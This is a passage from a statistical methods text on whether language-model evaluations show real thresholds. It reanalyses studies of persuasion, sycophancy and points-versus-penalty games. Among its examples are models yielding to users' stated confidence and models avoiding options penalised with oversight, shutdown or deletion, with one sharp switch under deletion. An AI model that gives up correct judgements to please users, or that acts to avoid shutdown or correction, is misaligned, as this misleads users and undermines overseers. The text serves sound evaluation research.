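- A jump survives, although its height changes.
- A stretch where the outcome is exactly constant stays constant. If a response is flat at 0.3 up to some level and then falls, no choice of scale will straighten it.

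A change from a steep decline to a gentler one can disappear when the measurement scale changes. So can a flat stretch at the floor, where rounding or a finite number of samples can hide a continuing decline. Most of the bends in Wang and Koch's cell means are one of these two kinds. The most convincing shape for a claim about a safe zone is therefore a flat stretch well away from 0 and 1, followed by a change.

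The right scale depends on what the threshold is for. A developer who wants to know how often Sonnet will adopt a distant position needs the probability, which is close to zero from distance 4 onwards. An analyst who claims that the model processes distant arguments differently, as Wang and Koch suggest when they write about a phase change, has to justify the choice of scale or show that the bend appears on several scales.

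For yes-or-no outcomes, a segmented logistic regression fits the two lines on the log-odds scale. For probabilities read from the model, the analyst should fit the same kind of curve to the final probabilities rather than average the log-odds of individual trials, because very small probabilities would dominate the average. In Wang and Koch's data, some of these very small probabilities are artificial. The providers of GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max return at most five tokens per answer, so at least two of the seven digits are always missing, and Wang and Koch assign every missing digit a log-probability of −100. This is harmless on the probability scale, since the returned tokens cover more than 99% of the total probability for the digits. On the log-odds scale, however, a digit with a true probability of 0.5% would move from −5.3 to about −100.

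### Zeros from 20 sampled answers

Sonnet's zeros might seem to be an artefact of another kind, because 20 sampled answers per trial can easily miss a small probability. That objection is correct for a single trial but not for a cell mean. Distances 5 and 6 have 87 trials between them, or 1,740 sampled answers, and the published means imply that none of these answers landed on the argued position. If the answers are independent and each has probability $p$ of doing so, the chance of this result is

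$$(1-p)^{1740}$$

which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.0017. The same limit applies to the average if $p$ varies from trial to trial. So for these dilemmas and these arguments, Sonnet's average probability of adopting the argued position is probably below 0.002, compared with 0.106 at distance 3. Coarse sampling did not create the drop.

The limit is much looser for dilemmas that Wang and Koch did not test. The 87 trials come from only 54 dilemmas, and Sonnet tends to switch either completely or not at all. If it would switch on 5% of all such dilemmas, a sample of 54 would include none of them about 6% of the time. A plateau at "exactly zero" therefore describes the sample fairly, but the rate for moral dilemmas in general could be several percent.

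Twenty answers are also too few for the log-odds scale. A limit of 0.0017 corresponds to log-odds of −6.4, only slightly lower than the −6.2 at distance 4. Sonnet's log-odds might keep falling steeply after distance 4 or level off there, and distinguishing the two would take tens of thousands of answers, not 1,740.

### Distance, starting view and the neutral midpoint

A decline must end because of the measurement scale, but this doesn't account for the large drop in Sonnet's response between distances 3 and 4. That drop could be due to a feature of the design that is unrelated to distance.

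The trial counts in the preprint's published tables fit only if opposing arguments include those for 4, the neutral midpoint. Each starting view then faces four targets, at the distances shown here. The preprint's glossary, however, defines opposing arguments as those for positions on the other side of 4. By that definition, a model that starts at 5 could face only arguments for 3, 2 and 1, at distances 2, 3 and 4. That would give three opposing trials per dilemma and none at distance 1, but the tables have four per dilemma, and Sonnet has 16 trials at distance 1.

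| Starting view | Neutral (4) | One step past neutral | Two steps past | Far end of the scale | Sonnet's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 or 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| 1 or 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 33 |

Distance 1 occurs only with the mildest starting views, and distance 6 only with the most extreme. The position argued for also changes with distance. It is neutrality in all of Sonnet's trials at distance 1, 57% at distance 2, 47% at distance 3, and none from distance 4 onwards.

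Sonnet may therefore be willing to retreat to neutral but not to change sides. Suppose a hypothetical model moves to neutral half the time when an argument recommends it, however far away neutral is, and never moves past it. With Sonnet's trial counts, its cell means would be 0.50, 0.28 and 0.24 at distances 1 to 3 and zero after that. The best-fitting lines would meet at 4.17, close to Sonnet's published breakpoint of 4.08 (interval 3.42 to 4.44). They would meet at the same point if the model moved to neutral 20% or 90% of the time, because changing the rate only stretches the curve vertically. With the trial counts of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the lines would meet at 4.34 and 4.28, also inside the published intervals. The design therefore produces a threshold near distance 4 for any model that will move to the midpoint but not past it.

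Other published figures for Sonnet are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it. In trials at distance 4 or more, its original answer still loses about 0.26 of its probability on average, but almost none of this goes to the argued position. Sonnet closes 12% of the gap according to the published figures, which, together with this loss, suggests that the displaced probability moves roughly two steps. That is close to the average distance to the midpoint in those trials, 2.5 steps, but a model that met every distant argument about halfway would move by a similar amount.

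Some models clearly cross the midpoint. At distance 4, where every target is past neutral, GPT-5.4-mini gains 0.109, Qwen-3.7-Max 0.156 and DeepSeek 0.163. Reluctance to cross the midpoint therefore cannot fully explain these models' results, though it might still make their curves steeper between distances 3 and 4. For Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose means never exceed 0.003 from distance 4 onwards, this reluctance could still fully explain the results without a distance threshold.

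Even for Sonnet, the cell means don't show whether the switches were retreats to neutral or changes of side. Its total gain at distance 2 is equivalent to about 14 complete switches in 37 trials. The argument was for neutral in 21 of those trials and for the position just past it in the other 16, so either group could contain all of the switches.

Wang and Koch's regression with a squared distance term partly accounts for the starting view, since it also controls for how extreme the model's own answer is. The confound remains because distance is the number of steps from the starting view to neutral plus the number of steps past neutral. If the starting view is held fixed, distance can increase only when the target moves further past neutral.

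They also test whether the effect of distance depends on the starting view. The interaction is significant for Sonnet (+0.046), Phi-4 (+0.044) and DeepSeek (−0.060), and they interpret a positive value as stronger resistance when the model's own view is more extreme. It could instead be one of Loftus's removable interactions. Trials with extreme starting views cover only distances 3 to 6, where Sonnet's response is already close to the floor, so a line fitted to them must be fairly flat. Trials with mild views cover distances 1 to 4, where the response can still fall. If each model's responses followed a single curve for all starting views, given by that model's own cell means, the interactions would still have the published signs in all three models, though Sonnet's would be only about half as large.

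The deciding check is to split the trials by starting view and target, which gives the 12 combinations in the table above. Wang and Koch could do this with their existing data. Distance 3 is the most informative because it occurs with all three starting views. Sonnet has 33 trials there in which the target is neutral, 21 in which it is one step past neutral and 16 in which it is two steps past. The gains should be about the same in all three groups if distance matters, but nearly all in the first group if neutrality matters. Wang and Koch could also drop every trial with a neutral target and refit the two lines to the remaining three trials per dilemma. If the breakpoint near 4 disappears, the midpoint caused it.

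The experiment also included arguments for more extreme positions on the model's own side, and arguments that pulled a neutral model to either side. None of these arguments crosses the midpoint, but they vary in distance, up to 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If the gain falls with distance in these trials too, reluctance to change sides cannot be the only cause. These trials cannot test the reported threshold, because none reaches distance 4.

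### Recording only the most probable answer

Many evaluations record one answer per trial and set the model to always give its most probable answer. This alone can create a jump. If the probability of yielding rises from 49% to 51% between two levels, the recorded rate of yielding goes from 0% to 100%.

Averaging over items makes the jump more gradual if the items cross 50% at different levels, as in the first section's example of items that switch. But the average can still change far more steeply than the underlying probabilities. For example, ten items might each have a probability of yielding within 4.5 percentage points of their average probability, which rises by 5 points per level.

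| Input level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of yielding | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Share of items where yielding is the most probable answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first row follows a straight line, and the second looks like a model that resists completely up to level 2 and gives in completely from level 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes the general case. If $Z$ is a continuous score and a benchmark counts a success whenever $Z$ exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, the benchmark reports $P(Z > \tau)$. The less $Z$ varies between items, the more steeply this probability rises, approaching a jump.

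Wang and Koch avoid the problem in their first experiment by using probabilities as the outcome. In the second, they count a model as committed to a planted answer if that answer ends up more probable than the model's original one. GPT-4o's commitment rate of 90% could therefore come from planted answers that were barely more probable than the original ones or from planted answers that were nearly certain. They use a similar cut-off in the third experiment, where a model conforms to its group if the probability of its initial answer falls below 0.5.

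The first experiment also uses the most probable answer to set the input level, because it measures distance from the model's most probable digit. DeepSeek gives that digit an average probability of only 0.69, so a second digit must sometimes be nearly as probable. If 5 has a probability of 0.41 and 4 has 0.39, the trial counts as starting from 5, although 4 is almost as likely. Such errors in the input level mix trials from neighbouring distances and blur any real jump, which is the opposite of the effect of a cut-off in the outcome.

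Sampling repeatedly at an ordinary temperature, or reading the probabilities directly, solves this problem for the outcome variable. If a deployed system always gives its most probable answer, its users do experience the jump, but this does not show that the model's preferences changed abruptly.

### All-or-nothing scores and emergent abilities

Scoring can have a similar effect when a response counts as correct only if every part of it is correct. Suppose a model gets each of ten fields in a form right with probability $s$, independently of the others. Its expected share of correct fields is $s$, but its chance of getting all ten right is $s^{10}$.

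| Input level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fields correct | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Share of forms fully correct | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.349 | 1.000 |

The share of correct fields rises in a straight line, but two lines that meet at 4.63 fit the share of perfect forms very closely. This can happen even if the fields are not independent, though the effect weakens as errors cluster. If a model gets either all ten fields right or all ten wrong on each form, the two scores are identical.

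This kind of scoring was central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as absent from smaller models and appearing suddenly once size or computing power passes a threshold. On a task given with a few examples in the prompt, performance stays at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. Multi-step reasoning was one such ability.

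In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If the probability of each correct token rises smoothly with scale, a score that requires an exact match can stay near zero over a wide range of scales and then rise sharply. When they plotted continuous scores for the same kinds of task, the curves were mostly smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they objected to treating the resulting jumps as unpredictable changes in the models, not to all-or-nothing scores themselves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they also accepted that some discontinuities could be genuine.

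Alpay and Alakkad (2026) proved a formal version of this argument in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. If a model's confidence in the right answer rises towards 1 with scale, and the score is 0 below a cut-off and 1 at or above it, the score must jump at the step where confidence crosses the cut-off, however small the steps in confidence are. A jump in such a score is therefore not evidence of a jump in confidence. They also proved that if the score is a continuous function of confidence, small enough steps in confidence produce only small steps in the score.

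They also work out how much more scale an all-or-nothing score needs before it rises when there are more fields to get right. If the error on a single field shrinks in proportion to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda$ is the scale, their bound on the scale needed for $k$ fields is $k^{1/\alpha}$ times the bound for one. With ten fields and $\alpha = 1$, the factor is 10. The paper states that the score passes the cut-off no earlier than this bound, but the proof shows only that it will have passed by then. If the error on one field is exactly $a/\lambda$ for a constant $a$, the chance of getting all ten right reaches one half at about 7.5 times the scale needed for one field.

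The theorem allows for jumps that do not come from the scoring, and later studies found sharp changes in continuous scores too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared checkpoints of language models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability of the correct choice, accuracy, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve at about the same loss.

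This rules out the all-or-nothing score as the only cause, but it does not rule out a floor. A continuous score removes artificial jumps, but a floor can still create an artificial kink. A model with no relevant knowledge gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of about one quarter. The probability can stay near that value while the model is still far from useful knowledge, then bend upwards as the knowledge grows.

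Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a different source of flat stretches. They scored 56 models by the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct choice. Under this score, performance on questions in Persian rose smoothly with computing power, but performance on arithmetic and on MMLU, a broad test of 14,042 questions, still rose sharply. When they grouped the questions by difficulty, performance on easy questions improved, worsened and then improved again, while performance on hard ones worsened and then improved.

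One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from". On average, smaller models gave the correct choice a probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to one that would be correct without the "doesn't". Below the apparent threshold, the trends for easy and hard questions roughly cancelled, so the overall score barely changed. It rose sharply when scores on the easy questions started to improve again. Averaging produced the flat stretch, even though the score was continuous and the models were changing throughout.

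Averaging can also hide real jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that results from training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two separate groups. Some runs then acquire the ability and others do not, so the average over runs may rise gradually with scale. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations during one training run. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

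An evaluator with a graded input should fit the same two lines to more than one outcome and more than one subset of the items. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly treats claims about scale as stronger if they hold up under different scores, subsets, prompts and tests of the mechanism. A breakpoint that appears for exact matches but not for the share of correct fields comes from the scoring rule. If it appears for both but moves when the analyst drops one kind of target, as Sonnet's might without the arguments for neutral, it comes from the design.

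## Other models of an abrupt change, and designs that could reveal one

Segmented regression estimates where a response bends, but not how abrupt the bend is, how much test items differ, or how probable it is that there is no bend. Other models estimate these directly, but they need more informative data, so the choice of levels and items matters as much as the choice of model. As before, "own arithmetic" marks figures calculated from published results.

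### Logistic curves and switch points

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, used a logistic curve to study how nine language models respond to described pain. In their game, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its stated goal is to maximise points. Picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10. They ran the prompt 50 times at each pain level $x$ and fitted

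$$P(\text{picks 3}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}$$

The fitted probability is one half at $-\beta_0/\beta_1$, which the paper calls the switch point. In the paper, a model makes a trade-off if most of its answers change once the pain passes a "critical threshold". The table shows how many of the 50 answers were 3 at each level for three models. This report calculated the switch points from the published counts and slopes.

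| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 to 10 | Slope | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.79 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 50 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.61 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.18 | 0.55 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers change completely within two levels. GPT-4o's drop sharply from level 2 to level 3 and then more slowly. A logistic curve has only one slope parameter, so it can't match both parts of GPT-4o's decline. It predicts 86% at level 2 and 56% at level 3, where the observed shares were 100% and 40%. The fitted switch point is therefore above 3, even though most answers had already changed at level 3. GPT-4o mini has a significant slope but a switch point below the tested range, and Keeling and colleagues rightly don't count it as a trade-off on this scale.

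Three other models never picked 3 at any of the ten pain levels, although they always picked it in a control prompt that didn't mention pain. Their behaviour changes somewhere between no pain and the mildest level, a range the experiment didn't test.

Fifty runs of one prompt measure the response to that prompt fairly precisely, with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. Because there is only one item, averaging over items can't hide a jump. But the data don't show whether another wording would give the same switch point, and Keeling and colleagues expect it would not.

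Later studies applied the method to other models and penalties. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) reran the game on Gemma-2-9B-it. The model almost always avoided the painful option at every pain level, so a switch point can't be estimated from its answers. Their other experiments used the difference between the model's internal scores for the digits 2 and 3, which could show a graded response to pain even when nearly every sampled answer is 2.

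*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences to the user. It defines the "price of inconvenience" as the payment a model accepts with a probability of one half. For pain at half the user's tolerance, GPT-4o's price was almost €150, four models began to accept at €1 to €5, and Mixtral refused. "Price" is a better word than "threshold" here because it doesn't suggest an abrupt change.

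With many items, each one can have its own midpoint $m_i$:

$$P(y_{ix}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-m_i)}}, \qquad m_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

Here the threshold is a distribution of item midpoints $m_i$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The steepness $k$ measures how abruptly a typical item switches. Since $k(x-m_i) = kx - km_i$, the model is a logistic regression with a random intercept, which standard software can fit.

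A pooled curve can be much shallower than the curves for individual items. If each item's curve has a steepness of 6 and the midpoints have a standard deviation of one level, a single curve fitted to the averages would have a steepness of about 1.6. It would take 2.7 levels to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with 0.7 for each item.

This model suits yes-or-no outcomes when the same items appear at many levels. If every item switches cleanly, a steeper curve always fits better, so $k$ has no finite estimate and the software stops at an arbitrary large number. The analyst can then use a Bayesian prior to keep $k$ finite, or report the two levels between which each item switched.

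### Models that measure abruptness

A smooth-transition model has a separate parameter for how quickly the slope changes. The statisticians David Bacon and Donald Watts proposed a model of this kind for two intersecting lines in 1971. One convenient version is

$$f(x) = a + bx + \frac{c}{s}\ln\!\left(1+e^{s(x-\psi)}\right)$$

The slope changes gradually from $b$ to $b+c$ and is halfway between them at $\psi$. The middle 80% of the change occurs within $4.4/s$ levels, where $s$ is the steepness. As $s$ grows, the curve approaches the kink that segmented regression assumes. The bend is abrupt if the interval for $s$ includes only large values. If the interval includes only small values, the analyst should report a gradual transition and its width.

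The levels have to be close enough together to show that width. Suppose the slope changes by 0.4 per level around $\psi = 3.5$. At whole-number levels, a transition with $s = 6$ differs from a perfect kink by at most about 0.003, so a study with levels 1 to 6 would need an enormous number of trials to distinguish the two. At level 3.5, the difference would be 0.046.

Sometimes theory predicts the whole curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied prompts that contain $N$ example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist. Their outcome is the probability that the model answers the next question as the persona would. They treat each example as evidence that the persona is wanted, but assume that further examples add less and less. They also varied activation steering, which adds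 a vector of strength $m$ to the model's internal activations. Their formula for the log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ reflects the model's initial tendency, $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ how fast its effect weakens. The probability reaches one half at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In an invented example without steering, let $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Then $N^*$ is 16.

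| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the persona's answer | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The formula contains no breakpoint, and the climb from 10% to 90% stretches from about 3 examples to about 38. On an axis where the number of examples doubles at each step, this still looks like a sudden change between 8 and 32.

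Bigelow and colleagues used the formula to predict the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. This is a real test of the formula, but it doesn't cover new personas. Because the researchers fitted the formula to averages over many questions, single questions could still switch abruptly at different values of $N$.

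They warn that behaviour might change suddenly after some threshold of context. In their model, this threshold is the point where the persona's answer becomes more likely than not, so a developer who keeps $N$ just below it faces almost the same risk as one who goes just above it. It would be more useful to find the number of examples at which the probability reaches an unacceptable level, which might be 1% rather than 50%.

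### Contrasts between neighbouring levels

An analyst can also avoid fitting a curve. If each item appears at every level, the average step from level $x$ to the next is

$$D_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{i,x+1} - y_{i,x}\right)$$

Resampling whole items gives an interval for each step. A significant step does not establish a threshold, because a straight line also produces significant steps if the study is large enough. To claim a jump between two adjacent levels, the analyst should test whether that step is larger than the average of the others, and correct for having searched for the largest. This approach is best when there are only a few levels, or when the levels are ordered but have no meaningful spacing.

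Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used differences between neighbouring levels to classify responses in a version of the points game. They replaced pain with consequences that might matter to an AI system: reduced computing power, capability restrictions, oversight, shutdown, deletion, and free time as a reward. They tested eight models at levels 0 to 10, with 50 answers per level. For each of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, they calculated a logistic switch point and described the shape of the response.

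The two methods give very different numbers of thresholds. Among the 23 combinations with a significant slope, the paper's table lists 16 switch points inside the tested range, although its text gives 15. Classifying the curves by shape gives only four "binary switches". Any curve that crosses one half has a switch point.

The rule for shapes also has problems. It classifies a response as "unstable" if a single step goes the wrong way, unless all the steps are very small. If the true share fell in a straight line from 90% at level 0 to 10% at level 10, with 50 answers per level, chance would reverse at least one step in roughly 85% of studies (own arithmetic). Many of the 22 "unstable" combinations could therefore have orderly responses. The rule also classifies a response as "gradual" if it is flat except for one sudden drop of 30 percentage points, because the standard deviation of its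 steps is only 0.09, below the limit of 0.1.

Two of the binary switches are nevertheless among the clearest jumps in any of these studies. When the penalty was deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 every time up to level 4 and never from level 5 up. It would probably pick 3 more than 94% of the time at level 4 and less than 6% of the time at level 5 (own arithmetic). Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as the model weighing a risk, with 50% as the limit. The model may instead respond to the number 5 as the middle of the printed scale. An evaluator could check this by running the same prompt with a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus picked 3 at level 0 and never above it, so it responded to the presence of the penalty, not its size.

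In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a user's stated confidence affects how often a model gives up a moral judgement. The model first judges whether the narrator's action in a short account was wrong or acceptable. The user then gives the opposite view and says they are leaning towards it, "fairly confident" or "certain". Each trial has a matched control that leaves out only the user's opinion. The effect is the share of answers that change minus the share that change in the control.

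The table gives the effects for five of the ten models in their main comparison, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the steps. The intervals come from a bootstrap over the 240 accounts.

| Model | Leaning | Fairly confident | Certain | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 | +7.3 (3.3 to 11.5) | +5.4 (2.3 to 9.0) |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 | +14.6 (10.4 to 18.8) | −18.8 (−22.9 to −14.4) |
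| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 | −21.2 (−26.0 to −16.7) | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 | −5.2 (−8.3 to −2.3) | +2.5 (0.0 to 5.0) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.8) | −0.6 (−2.3 to 1.0) |

Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model that clearly yields more at both steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 yields most to the least confident user, and GPT-5-mini is most affected by the middle level. The preprint's text also lists GPT-5.6-sol among the models with a drop at the first step, but its interval for that step includes zero.

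These results show whether more confidence always has more effect, but they can't locate a threshold. Two lines that meet at the middle level fit any three means perfectly, and nobody knows whether "fairly confident" is halfway between the other two levels. The middle wording also adds that the user has "thought about it", which might have its own effect. To look for a threshold, an evaluator could state the user's confidence as a percentage and test ten or more values.

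### Breakpoints that vary by item

The same study also shows how much items can differ. Huang and Zhang asked each model every question 21 times beforehand. When the user was fairly confident, Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed by 91.7 percentage points on the ten items where its first answers were most divided, and by 17.5 points on the items where all 21 agreed. An item near the model's own decision boundary should switch at a lower input level than the others.

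For outcomes that bend instead of switching, each item can have its own breakpoint:

$$y_{ix} = a_i + b\,x + c\,\max(0,\; x-\psi_i) + \text{error}, \qquad \psi_i \sim N(\psi, \omega^2)$$

The threshold again follows a distribution across items, with mean $\psi$ and standard deviation $\omega$. A small $\omega$ would support the claim that the model has one limit for all items. If $\omega$ is two levels, a single threshold describes few of the items. The R package segmented can fit a version of this model.

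A model with a separate breakpoint for each item needs many levels per item. A kink has four coefficients, and each dilemma in Wang and Koch's study has only four opposing trials, so fitting a kink to one dilemma would usually leave no degrees of freedom to test the fit. Even when the model pools information across items, noise can make identical breakpoints look different. The analyst should therefore compare this model with one that has a common breakpoint, using items left out of the fit.

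### A probability for "no break"

A Bayesian analysis can treat "no break" as one of the possible answers. The analyst assigns it a prior probability, often one half, and chooses prior distributions for the breakpoint and the slopes. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{break}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{no break}\mid\text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{break})}{P(\text{no break})} \times \frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{break})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no break})}$$

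The last fraction is the Bayes factor. Each of its two probabilities is an average over all parameter values that the prior allows, so a model that could fit almost anything gains less from a good fit. The result is a probability that a breakpoint exists and, if it does, a distribution for its location, which can have several separate peaks. A sample without a clear bend raises the probability of "no break" instead of counting as a failed fit.

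A rough version uses the BIC penalty of $\ln n$ for each of the two extra parameters:

$$\ln(\text{Bayes factor}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LR} - 2\ln n\right)$$

Wang and Koch call five breakpoints tightly identified. With equal prior probabilities, the published fits give these breakpoints probabilities of about 0.27 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.69 for GPT-5.4, 0.76 for Phi-4 and above 0.99 for DeepSeek-V3.2 (own arithmetic).

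The approximation treats trials as independent, and its usual justification fails when there is no breakpoint, so the numbers are only a guide. A full analysis also depends on the priors. A prior that allows very large changes of slope lowers the probability of a break, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors. As with AIC, the result covers only the models compared, so adding a hump as a third option could lower DeepSeek's probability.

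This approach is most useful when the absence of a threshold would itself be an important finding. Grønneberg and colleagues prove that in large samples the Bayesian estimate of a jump's location also has a smaller mean squared error than the least-squares estimate.

### Designing a study to find a threshold

Every item should appear at every level. This removes the kind of confounding between distance and starting view found in Wang and Koch's first experiment. It also makes comparisons more precise. If outcomes at two levels have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $r$ within items, the variance of the average difference is

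$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}$$

With $r = 0.5$, a study that uses the same items at every level needs half as many items as one that uses different items at each level. An evaluator can't do this for some features, such as distance on a seven-point scale, but can repeat an objection any number of times on every item.

A design should have at least three levels on each side of the suspected threshold, because two can't show whether the trend on that side is linear. Six levels are enough only if the change falls between the third and fourth, so ten to twelve are safer.

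Extra levels near the suspected threshold help distinguish a jump from a steep curve. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the pain game, these would lie between 2 and 4. A model might react oddly to "pain ranked 2.5", so the evaluator should first check that fractions don't disturb the response elsewhere on the scale. The evaluator can use a pilot study to choose the levels, but should then run the main study on new items, because the pilot data already influenced the design. Huang and Zhang ran a similar check on their main result, using 80 new items and paraphrasing every user line.

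Two kinds of control are useful at the bottom of the range. One leaves out the feature, like the prompt that doesn't mention pain. The other mentions it at level zero, as Mikaelson and colleagues did. If the model behaves differently under the two controls, it is responding to the mention of the feature. If it behaves the same under both but differently at level 1, it is responding to the presence of any amount.

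The number of items usually matters more than the number of repeated answers. With $n$ items and $r$ answers per item, the variance of a cell mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(s_{\text{item}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{answer}}^2}{r}\right)$$

More answers per item reduce only the second term.

Results also vary with the wording of the feature. Huang and Zhang compared two wordings of a mild objection, "I don't think your answer is right" and an earlier version, and found a difference of 20.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, much more than the effect of either step in stated confidence. Each level should therefore have several wordings, divided evenly among the items.

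Finally, the evaluator should write down a decision rule before collecting the data. Huang and Zhang openly state that they chose their main tests after a first analysis, and that their correction for multiple tests doesn't account for that choice. For a claim that the input has little effect up to some level, the rule might require all of the following:

1. A test that keeps each item's trials together rejects a straight line at the 5% level.
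2. The 95% interval for the breakpoint is no wider than 1.5 levels and stays out of the outermost gaps.
3. The slope below the breakpoint is close to zero, with a 95% interval inside limits set in advance, such as −0.03 to 0.03 per level.
4. The bend also appears on a second outcome scale.

The evaluator should also decide what to report if only some conditions hold. If the data meet only the first condition, for example, the evaluator would report that the response is not linear but that its shape is unclear.

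### Simulating the whole analysis

Before running the study, the evaluator can test the analysis on artificial data whose true shape is known. For a study with six levels, 70 items and one yes-or-no answer per item at each level, they could start with these three curves. All values are illustrative.

| Shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
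| Smooth S-curve, midpoint 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Kink at 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The S-curve is $0.1 + 0.4/(1+e^{2(x-4.5)})$. Its midpoint is off-centre to make the test difficult. The best two lines through its six values meet at 3.23 and remove 91% of the squared error that a single line leaves, so an analyst could easily mistake the curve for the kink. If the midpoint were at the centre, 3.5, two lines would hardly improve on one, and the simulation would make the analysis look better at rejecting smooth curves than it is.

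The simulation then has five steps:

1. For each item $i$, draw a number $u_i$ from a standard normal distribution. For each of its six trials, draw another, $e_{ix}$, and combine them as $z_{ix} = \sqrt{\rho}\,u_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_{ix}$.
2. Record a yes at level $x$ if $\Phi(z_{ix}) \le f(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $f$ is one of the three curves. Delete any trials that the real study would be likely to lose.
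3. Run the complete analysis, including the search for the breakpoint, the test, the bootstrap and the decision rule.
4. Record whether the analysis declares a threshold, whether the fitting routine converges, and whether the interval contains 3.5.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times for each curve.

The parameter $\rho$ determines how much the trials of one item resemble each other. At 0 they are unrelated. At 1 no item switches more than once: about 40% switch somewhere between levels 1 and 6, half never give a yes, and about a tenth always do. The average over many items follows $f(x)$ in either case, so the evaluator can change the variation between items without changing the shape. A pilot study can suggest a realistic value, but it is worth trying several. If the outcome is a probability instead of a yes or no, step 2 can use

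$$p_{ix} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(f(x)) - \sqrt{\rho}\,u_i}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

The three records mean different things for each curve.

| True shape | Declares a threshold | Converges | Interval contains 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | False alarms, at most 5% | How often a breakpoint appears by chance | No true value to contain |
| Smooth S-curve | How often a smooth change passes as a threshold | How often the routine fits two lines anyway | No true breakpoint to contain |
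| Kink | Power, ideally 80% or more | Whether failures are a practical problem | Coverage, about 95% |

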